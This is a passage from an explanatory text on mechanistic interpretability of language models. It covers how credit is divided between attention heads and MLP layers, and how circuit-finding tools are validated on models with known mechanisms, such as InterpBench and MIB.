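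Hanna and colleagues then tested the whole circuit by giving the model corrupted input everywhere except along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was 0.727, about nine tenths of the original. When they corrupted only the circuit, the difference fell to −0.366, meaning the model assigned more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

These results are good evidence that the heads fetch the year and the MLP layers do the comparison. The form in which the heads deliver the year is less clear. When plotted in two dimensions, their outputs lie in order of the start year, which looks like a convenient input for a comparison. But removing those dimensions changed little. Erasing everything about the year that a linear classifier could read from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 0.647. The MLP layers may use the information in a non-linear form, or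 some of it may arrive by another route.

The circuit also runs on prompts where a later year is wrong. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same components and again predicts years after 1732.

### Recalling facts

In factual recall, heads do more than deliver. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts each for the largest GPT-2 model and for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and described three steps:

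1. Early MLP layers gather information about the subject at its last token, "Music".
2. Heads bring information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. Heads in later layers pick out the matching attribute from the subject's vector and write it at the last position.

For the first step, they measured what share of the 50 tokens that the subject's vector most favoured also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers lowered this share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling the attention layers lowered it by less than 30 per cent. For the third step, they stopped the last position from attending to the subject across several middle and upper layers, and the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent.

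The heads evidently also select the answer from the information in the subject's vector. In 68.2 per cent of prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. In the subject's own vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. In roughly a third of these cases, a head's V and O matrices mapped the subject to the answer, which suggests that some heads store facts too. Geva and colleagues caution that translating intermediate vectors into tokens is approximate, so these ranks are estimates.

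The division of work may also differ between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models by corrupting the subject and then restoring one component at a time. Restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect in GPT and Llama models, whereas restoring early attention layers had the largest effect in Qwen and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

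Choe and colleagues' second test restored the model's state and then corrupted only the attention or only the MLP contribution. Corrupting the early MLP layers in GPT and Llama did substantial damage, in line with the first test, but corrupting early attention in the Qwen-based models made little difference. They concluded that this test doesn't suppress attention enough, and ran a third that sets the output of five consecutive layers to zero, which again supported attention. They may be right about the second test, but they rejected it after seeing that its result conflicted with the first, and that result could equally count as evidence against attention.

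Even within one model, how much credit a component gets depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses for the logit difference. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b. Subject heads raise facts about the Colosseum, including "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads raise many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last position also raise many countries without favouring the right one. "Italy" wins because all these contributions add up. An invented example with mixed heads left out shows the effect on the logits:

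| Component | "Italy" | "Spain" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Relation heads | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| MLP layers | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **2** |

If we measure "Italy" minus "Spain", the difference is 2 and the subject heads get all the credit. If we measure "Italy" minus "Rome", the difference is 3, and the relation heads and MLP layers share the credit equally while the subject heads get none.

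Chughtai and colleagues apply this point to the IOI circuit. To finish "John gave a drink to", a model has to predict both that a name should come next and which name it should be. The logit difference measures only the choice between the names, so it doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all. They accept that the choice between names is a valid topic, but want researchers to say that they have left the other part out. If MLP layers do much of that other part, an analysis based on the logit difference will overstate how much attention contributes to the behaviour.

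### Heads with several functions

A label such as "induction head" may also describe only one of several jobs a head does. In a four-layer model without MLP layers, head 1.4 attends sometimes to recent tokens, sometimes to the token after an earlier copy of the current one (induction), and sometimes from one indented line of code to a more deeply indented one. Researchers tested each behaviour by forcing the head to attend only to the first token at the relevant position. The share of correct predictions fell from 93 to 25 per cent on prompts for induction, from 100 to 4 per cent on prompts for indentation, and from 100 to 80 per cent on prompts for attention to recent tokens. Someone who had used only one set of prompts would have found a real effect but given the head too narrow a label.

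Anthropic researchers found similar cases in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across ordinary text. One head already known to help track the width of a line of text also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". It attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, an odd limit that the researchers found only by trying one year after another.

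A broad label can sometimes replace several narrow ones. For example, "fuzzy" induction covers heads for which the earlier token only has to resemble the current one. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line, to the line break after "dream", and then predicts another line break. The head matches the words' vowel sound, not the words. It copies what it finds as an ordinary induction head does, so it differs only in where it attends. Information about the sound must already be in the residual stream when the head reads it, so earlier components deserve some of the credit for detecting the rhyme.

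The word at an attended position can be misleading, as another head in Haiku shows. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, and the later head responds to the mismatch between the two countries. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Other African countries usually gave a higher weight than Zambia, with a median of 0.27, so the mismatch explains only part of the original 0.87. Luger and colleagues say that they only partially understand this head.

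### Induction heads and function-vector heads

When two functions often occur together, researchers can credit the wrong one. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Many researchers had attributed it mainly to induction heads. Another candidate is the function-vector head, whose output carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

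Each head got two scores. The induction score is the head's attention to the right position in a repeated sequence of random tokens. The function-vector score is how much the right answer's probability rises when the head's average output on correct examples is inserted into a prompt with shuffled example answers. The top 2 per cent of heads on each score hardly overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But the scores were related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

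Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first found that ablating heads of either kind hurt accuracy more than ablating random heads. They then ablated induction heads again but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy considerably. This suggests that earlier studies had credited induction with the effects of heads that do both.

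The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, though. Researchers choose induction heads by their attention pattern on random tokens, and function-vector heads by their effect on answers in the same kind of task as the final test. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for choosing and testing, which guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison would also choose the induction heads by their effect on answers. Yin and Steinhardt also left the MLP layers running, so their experiment compares two kinds of heads and doesn't measure attention's overall share of in-context learning.

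Which heads matter more also depends on how in-context learning is measured. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Part of the disagreement therefore arose because "in-context learning" referred to two different abilities.

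The functions may overlap because of how the heads develop during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and they saw no head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. One could test this by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

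### When attention gets too little credit

Some methods make the opposite mistake and give attention heads too little credit. Anthropic's attribution graphs show which features in a model influence which others on a given prompt, where a feature is a direction that researchers can link to a concept. The method treats every attention weight as a constant so that these influences are simple sums. As a result, the graph can show what a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did.

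*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer. This shows that the model copied the name, but the graph doesn't show how the model found the right word to copy.

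Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with query-key attributions. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for two positions is the product Q xᵢ · K xⱼ. Sparse autoencoders can write each of the two vectors approximately as a sum of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs:

> score ≈ Σₘ Σₙ zₘ(i) · zₙ(j) · (Q dₘ · K dₙ)

Here zₘ(i) is the strength of feature m at the current position and dₘ is its direction, and likewise for feature n at the earlier position. Constant terms and reconstruction errors make up the rest. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. The method also calculates each head's share of each connection in the graph, so researchers know which heads to examine.

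In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combine a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only from the calculation that determines where these heads attend, so the heads could still have moved the same information. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

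The method also showed heads doing work that one might have expected elsewhere in the network. When Haiku answers yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input that determines where these heads attend changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the natural guess that Haiku first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with "yellow". The comparison happens in the attention scores, whereas in GPT-2 small, MLP layers compare the years.

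Query-key attributions explain the score for one pair of positions, but the final attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Tracing also stops where the autoencoders reconstruct the vectors poorly. In a multiple-choice question, the heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changes the model's choice. But reconstruction errors hid much of how the model had worked out which option was correct, so most of the credit for that step is still unassigned.

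### A procedure for dividing credit

The following procedure combines the methods above. It starts from a clean prompt and a corrupted one, as in activation patching.

1. **Choose two measures.** One should compare the right answer with a close rival. The other should compare it with the average token, so that raising every name or every country also counts.
2. **Patch heads and MLP layers separately and together.** Put corrupted outputs into the clean run, first for the heads, then for the MLP layers, then for both, and record what share of the performance gap is lost each time.
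3. **Patch the heads again with the MLP layers pinned** at their clean values. Whatever effect remains doesn't pass through those layers.
4. **Separate where a head attends from what it moves** by patching its attention weights alone, then the information at each position alone, then both.
5. **Trace the inputs.** If a head's attention matters, find the components that wrote the features it matches. If the moved information matters, find the components that wrote that.
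6. **Report the unexplained share**, which is what remains missing when only the named components and routes receive clean input.

Step 2 needs all three results, because the first two don't generally add up to the third. These invented losses show what different arrangements would produce:

| Arrangement | Heads | MLP layers | Both | Both minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads fetch, MLP layers compute | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
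| Each contributes separately | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each can replace the other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | +0.8 |

In the first row, the behaviour needs both the heads and the MLP layers, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the work the heads do. Pinning the MLP layers in step 3 would remove nearly all of the heads' effect. That would show that the effect passes through those layers, but not which part does the comparing. To find that out, one has to examine what the heads pass on, as Hanna and colleagues did when they found that the heads raise "32" and the MLP layers raise the later years. In the third row, patching either part alone would suggest that neither matters, as happens with backup heads.

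Step 4 has a similar complication. When both the weights and the information change, the effect of new weights and the effect of new values don't add up to the whole change in the head's output. The rest comes from both changing together:

> joint effect = Σⱼ (A′ᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) · O V (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)

In the year-comparison task, the clean and corrupted prompts have the year in the same place, so the effect of new values should dominate. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, only the weights changed directly.

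The joint effect may often be too large to ignore. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence that where a model attends is linked to what information it moves. They also trained a substitute for an attention layer, made of separate features. When they limited each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. If several heads share one function, researchers should apply step 4 to the group as well as to each head.

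For the year-comparison circuit, the unexplained share in step 6 is about a tenth if the floor is a probability difference of zero. The IOI circuit recovers 87 per cent, but that figure includes whatever the MLP layers contribute. The account of the heads could therefore explain much less than 87 per cent, which would leave more than 13 per cent unexplained.

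## Testing the tool where the mechanism is known

Researchers use tools such as patching methods, search programs and autoencoders to work out how much each part of a model contributes to a behaviour, and any of these tools can be wrong. Suppose a search program reports that GPT-2 small compares years without using its MLP layers. Anyone who knows Hanna and colleagues' circuit would suspect the program. But if nobody had studied the behaviour before, a reader couldn't tell whether the result was a discovery about the model or an error of the tool.

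### Why start with an easy case

The argument for testing a tool on a known mechanism has four steps:

1. In an ordinary model, an error of the tool and a surprise about the model look alike.
2. If researchers know the mechanism independently of the tool, a wrong answer can only be the tool's error.
3. If the known case is also easier than the models they want to study, a tool that fails on it will probably fail on those models too.
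4. A tool that succeeds may still fail on harder models, so success only justifies the next test.

Failing an easy test can be stronger evidence about a tool than passing it. In an invented example, 100 of 200 new tools are reliable on large models, and 95 of the reliable tools and 60 of the others pass an easy test. Of the 45 tools that fail, only 5 are reliable, so a failure lowers our confidence in a tool from 50 to 11 per cent. Of the 155 that pass, 95 are reliable, so a pass raises our confidence only to 61 per cent.

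These figures assume that the test is easy for reliable tools. If it also failed 40 of the 100 reliable tools, for reasons that don't matter in real models, neither a pass nor a fail would be informative. Step 3 is therefore the weakest part of the argument, and whether it holds depends on how researchers build the known mechanism.

### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to know a mechanism is to write it oneself. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is the compiler behind the two synthetic circuits that Shi and colleagues used to check their tests. It accepts programs in a small language called RASP, whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLP layers can do. One such program calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An MLP layer outputs 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and a head then attends equally to all positions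 up to the current one. After "x a x b", the head's output is:

> (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

The compiler decides where each step goes, so researchers know which components and connections the program uses.

Compiled transformers look very different from trained ones, though. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero. Compiled models also never store several features in overlapping directions, whereas trained networks are thought to do so. A search program that only looked for non-zero weights could do very well on a compiled model but be useless on GPT-2.

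### Training a network to follow a given circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train a network by gradient descent, as usual, but force it to use a circuit chosen in advance. They start from a high-level program and assign each of its steps to a component of a new transformer. They then train the transformer with strict interchange intervention training, which uses the substitution tests for role claims as a training objective.

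Take a program that adds three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c. The base input is (1, 4, 2), and a second input, the source, is (6, 3, 8). Training asks for three things:

| Component that gets its value from the source run | Required output |
|---|---|
| none | 7 |
| the head assigned to a + b | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| a head with no assigned role | 7 |

Let N be the network and H the program. For a base input b with right answer y, and a source input s, the loss is:

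> loss = w₁ · error(N(b), y)
>
> + w₂ · error(N(b, V from s), H(b, V from s))
>
> + w₃ · error(N(b, U from s), y)

V stands for a step of the program and the component assigned to it, and U stands for a component without a role. The first term trains the network to do the task, and the second trains it to do the task with the assigned components. An earlier method used only these two terms. The third term, strictness, penalises the network if a component outside the circuit affects the answer.

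A program that computes 3x + 2 shows why the third term matters. Its assigned component outputs 3x, and two others output x and 2 − x. The total is right, and swapping the assigned component also gives the right result. But the other two components affect the output too, so the supposed circuit isn't the whole mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit often changed the output in networks trained without the strictness term, but had little effect in networks trained with it.

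InterpBench, the resulting collection, contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit with a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. The 16 main models gave the required output for every validation example, whether the swap affected a component inside or outside the circuit.

Even so, these circuits are known only in a limited sense. The strictness term requires only that an unused component can take its value from another input without changing the answer. The component may still output a constant that later layers rely on. When Gupta and colleagues replaced outputs with averages, only the circuit's components had an effect, but when they set outputs to zero, some of the others did too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable. The result is not very surprising,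 since the training objective permits such constants, but it means that the known circuits are correct for some types of ablation and not for others.

The network could also have a backup mechanism. In the original method, each training step swaps only one unused component. Evan, a researcher who later extended the method, suspects that two unused heads could both learn to do the assigned head's job, while a later MLP layer ignores whichever of the three outputs differs from the other two. The network would then pass every check even though part of its mechanism was outside the circuit. The proposed fix is to swap each unused component with 50 per cent probability, so that the network sometimes has to work without any of them. Evan presents this as speculation and does not show that the original models had such backups.

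### How the search methods scored

When the correct circuit is known, we can directly grade how well a search method ranks the connections. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models:

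- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) ablates connections one at a time and removes those that barely matter.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off. There are two versions, one for components and one for connections.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection from gradients.
- A refined version of edge attribution patching averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients.

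ACDC beat both versions of subnetwork probing and ordinary attribution patching. Against subnetwork probing on components, the p-value was about 0.0004, and a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand, had not separated ACDC from subnetwork probing, but this test with a known mechanism did.

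Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients, and concluded that the two are equally good on these tasks. With only 16 models, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. ACDC also did worse than three of the other methods on one task, and they leave the explanation to future work.

Ordinary attribution patching's poor result may be due more to the test than to the method. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models made no errors. Small gradients would impair a method that relies on them, even if it works on ordinary language models.

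### A known circuit within a larger benchmark

*MIB*, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, includes one model with a known circuit and four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The benchmark has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list.

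For the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections up to all of them. Let f(k) be the normalised faithfulness score of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections. The benchmark then calculates two areas:

> performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk
>
> distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Both measures cover circuit sizes from k = 0 to k = 1. A higher performance ratio is better, while the best distance is 0. If a method's circuits score 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, its performance ratio is 1, the same as for circuits that always match the model, but its distance is 0.5. The performance ratio suits researchers who want to find the parts that help with a task, and the distance suits those who want to explain everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer.

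Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with more than half of the connections get half the weight in each area. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the connections add at most about 0.01 to the distance, unless they overshoot badly. So two methods can have nearly the same distance even if only one of them finds good small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand.

The known circuit provides a check on these measures. The table compares each method's AUROC on that model with its distance for IOI in GPT-2 small:

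| Search method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
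| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Exact patching got the best score on GPT-2 small and the worst on the known circuit, where it did worse than the random ranking. *MIB* offers two explanations. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, so it can miss effects that appear only when several change together. Either problem could push a ranking towards chance, but exact patching scored 0.28 on the known circuit, which is well below chance. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72. The method may have systematically misjudged some group of connections.

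In the two rows for attribution patching, mean ablation did slightly better than the other ablation on the known circuit but much worse on GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 score uses resample ablation, which *MIB* acknowledges favours methods that use the same ablation to search for circuits. Without the known circuit, one might have concluded that mean ablation finds the wrong connections.

Small gaps in the AUROC column are weak evidence because the column comes from a single model. The random ranking scored 0.44 when the expected value is 0.5, so a difference of 0.06 can be luck. Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average on both measures across the ordinary models and tasks, but it did worse than ordinary attribution patching on the known circuit.

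The second track has no built-in mechanism, so a low score is ambiguous again. To test whether a model carries the one in addition, a researcher proposes a place in the residual stream where the model stores the carry. In 17 + 25, for example, the carry is 1. The researcher replaces it with the stored carry from 30 + 47, which is 0. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. DAS, the search for directions that Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues argued about, produced the expected answer in 65 per cent of cases in the best layer of Llama and 35 per cent in the best layer of Gemma. The lower figure could mean that DAS failed to find the carry in Gemma, or that Gemma doesn't add in this way.

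DAS generally did best in this track. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than single dimensions of the model's vectors. But DAS learns its directions from examples of the target variable, and the autoencoders don't, so the comparison shows which method works better when such examples exist.

### Later results on the same benchmark

In a public competition on MIB, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and one team entered two methods for finding variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports clear gains but no overall winner. A combination of four search methods had the highest performance ratio on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43, which means that its circuits recovered, on average over all circuit sizes, more than twice the full model's logit difference. A high ratio is useful for finding parts that favour the right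 name, but such circuits don't reproduce what the model does.

Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the data. This worked well on most tasks, with a distance of only 0.01 for IOI in Qwen. But on the colour questions in Llama, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. A third method, which scores whole paths from input to output, had a distance of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 for the same task in Qwen. Arad and colleagues list no score on the known circuit for any of the new entries, so we can't tell whether the methods that improved faithfulness were also better at recovering the right connections.

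In the variable track, the new methods added non-linear steps to DAS. This raised the average success rate for finding the variable for a city's continent in Llama from 75 per cent to 83 or 84. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use, and call for further controls. Two possible controls are a network with random weights and a trained network known not to compute the variable.

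### Cross-layer transcoders on the year comparison

When no built model suits a tool, researchers can use a behaviour that others have already explained by different means. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with cross-layer transcoders, the networks behind some of Anthropic's attribution graphs. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer using a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. In the cross-layer version, features read the input of one MLP layer and contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

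> output of MLP layer m ≈ sum over layers l ≤ m of D(l→m) · z(l)

Here z(l) holds the activations of the features that read from layer l, and D(l→m) is a learned matrix that determines what they add at layer m.

The year-comparison task is a sensible first test for this tool because MLP layers perform the comparison. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a transcoder for GPT-2 small that has 589,824 features and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The team built an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features with the largest effect. They then varied the start year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed each possible end year.

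Much of this fitted the earlier account. The graph showed information flowing from "11" to the last position, and many of the most influential features raised later years and lowered earlier ones. But other features had no clear counterpart among the neurons that Hanna and colleagues found:

| Feature | Effect on end years | Start years for which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | raises years above 12, especially those above 60 | no clear pattern |
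| Narrow range | raises years from about 10 to 30, lowers later ones | 6 to 14 |
| Single year | raises years around 11 | 11 |
| Small numbers | raises low years, lowers high ones | below 27 |
| Odd and even | raises even years, lowers odd ones | odd years |

The feature in the first row can raise "62" even when the start year is 90. The feature in the fourth row pushes towards wrong answers but ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.

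There are at least four possible reasons for the differences. Hanna and colleagues may have missed something real, such as a preference for even numbers. The transcoder may produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the network's. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, credits Chris Olah with the general point that a transcoder can do this. The choice of features may also explain the differences, since Goodfire selected them with one prompt and Hanna and colleagues used many. Finally, the measure of a feature's effect may not suit transcoders. It comes from work on ordinary transformers, where each component writes one vector to the residual stream, but a transcoder feature writes several. The measure also ignores how features interact.

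Goodfire mentions most of these possibilities and says the cause of some mismatches is unclear. Matching outputs wouldn't settle the question either, because on a single prompt researchers usually correct the transcoder's errors so that the model's activations come out exactly right, whatever the features mean. Barez and colleagues say that without this correction, a model whose MLP layers have been replaced by a cross-layer transcoder matches the original model's top prediction on only about half of prompts.

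Goodfire treats the similarities as support for the tool and suggests that the new features reveal richer structure in the model. On this reading, hardly any result could have counted against the tool. A pass mark set beforehand would have helped. It should apply to the features together, because no single feature or neuron can make the comparison alone. For example, it could require that the combined effect of the selected features switch from negative to positive within three years of the start year, for at least 80 of the 100 start years, and that ablating those features halve the model's preference for valid years. If the transcoder failed, the team could repeat the test with features selected on many prompts, which would rule out one of the four explanations.

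### Published circuits as an answer key

Published circuits can also serve to grade a search method. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program by reinforcement learning to remove connections from GPT-2 small, with a reward for small circuits that stay faithful. The program practised on versions of three tasks (IOI, comparing years and Python documentation) and then worked on seven new ones without further training. For six of these, earlier researchers had named the components responsible:

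| Task | Connections kept | Published components recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 628 | 7 of 7 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 480 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 5 of 5 |
| Syllogism with opposites | 779 | 9 of 9 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 3 of 3 |

Khadka argues that this check is independent of the reward, because people chose the published components without using it. The program recovered 42 of the 44 components in total. But the circuits are large. A circuit with 480 connections has 960 connection ends, or about six for each of the 158 nodes in this analysis of GPT-2 small, counting the input and output. If a component counts as recovered when the circuit keeps any of its connections, a random set of 480 connections would probably include nearly all 44.

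A second control used random sets of connections, but it measured only their faithfulness, which was about zero. Removing the program's circuit also destroyed the behaviour. Both results suggest that the circuits contain connections that matter, but we would also need to know how many other components they include to show that they match the published circuits. ACDC found a circuit for the "he" or "she" task with only 67 connections. Recovering all seven components with so few connections would be much stronger evidence.

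The choice of tasks also made the check easier. Before the program starts, attribution patching reduces about 32,000 connections to 3,000 candidates. Khadka left out induction, one of the best-studied behaviours, because a faithful circuit for it required around 16,000 candidates. The results therefore cover only behaviours for which this first step kept most of the connections that mattered.

### Can an artificial test be trusted?

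The most common complaint about constructed models is that they are unrealistic. This is plainly true of compiled weights, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Their own trained models are closer to normally trained ones than compiled models are. On one task where they compared the weights, their model's distribution was much more like that of a normally trained network. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of model and ablated everything it rejected. After ablation, their models' accuracy tracked that of normally trained models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did.

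Each InterpBench model still has only one task, and Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them because the models have too few features to find. Evan tried to make such models more like language models by training several circuits into one model so that they share an MLP layer. Evan hoped some neurons would respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do, but ran out of time to check.

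Realism may matter less if the test is easy. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these models won't give faithful results in the largest language models. This is convincing if the cause of the failure also occurs in large models, but unusually small gradients might not. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly on InterpBench, but it scored 0.73 to 0.78 on *MIB*'s model with a known circuit, which was among the better results. Researchers should therefore reject a tool only after it fails on known mechanisms built in different ways.

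Conversely, a tool may pass because the constructed model lacks the difficulties of real ones. Strict training discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, so InterpBench may contain no backup heads like those that would mislead the tool in GPT-2 small. To test for this, researchers could train a network with two copies of a circuit, where the second takes over when the first fails, and check whether the tool finds both. They could do the same for other known problems, such as dormant routes that a patch can activate. A pass would then show which difficulties the tool can handle, but not that real models contain no others.

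Testing a tool on published circuits avoids the problem of realism, but those circuits aren't ground truth. The IOI circuit fails its hardest completeness tests, and Haklay and colleagues found doubtful labels in other published work. If a tool's result differs from a published circuit, the tool may be right. A match is some evidence for the tool if the published analysis used a different method, but many of these circuits come from patching, so a search program based on patching may repeat their mistakes. Knowing what a network computes isn't enough either, since many different circuits fitted the XOR networks perfectly. The test requires knowing the mechanism itself, at the level of detail the tool reports. InterpBench specifies the role of whole heads and MLP layers, so it can't be used to grade a claim about directions inside them.

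Finally, people can tune a tool until it does well on the benchmark. *MIB* guards against this with a private test set, which for IOI uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. But new names don't change the model or its mechanism, so a method tuned to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small would still do well. Partly because repeated work on the same few tasks can produce narrow improvements, *MIB* also includes two tasks that interpretability researchers had hardly studied. InterpBench's models and circuits are public, so people can tune tools to them too. Training one of these models usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card, so benchmark organisers could train new models for every round and keep the circuits secret until all entries are in.
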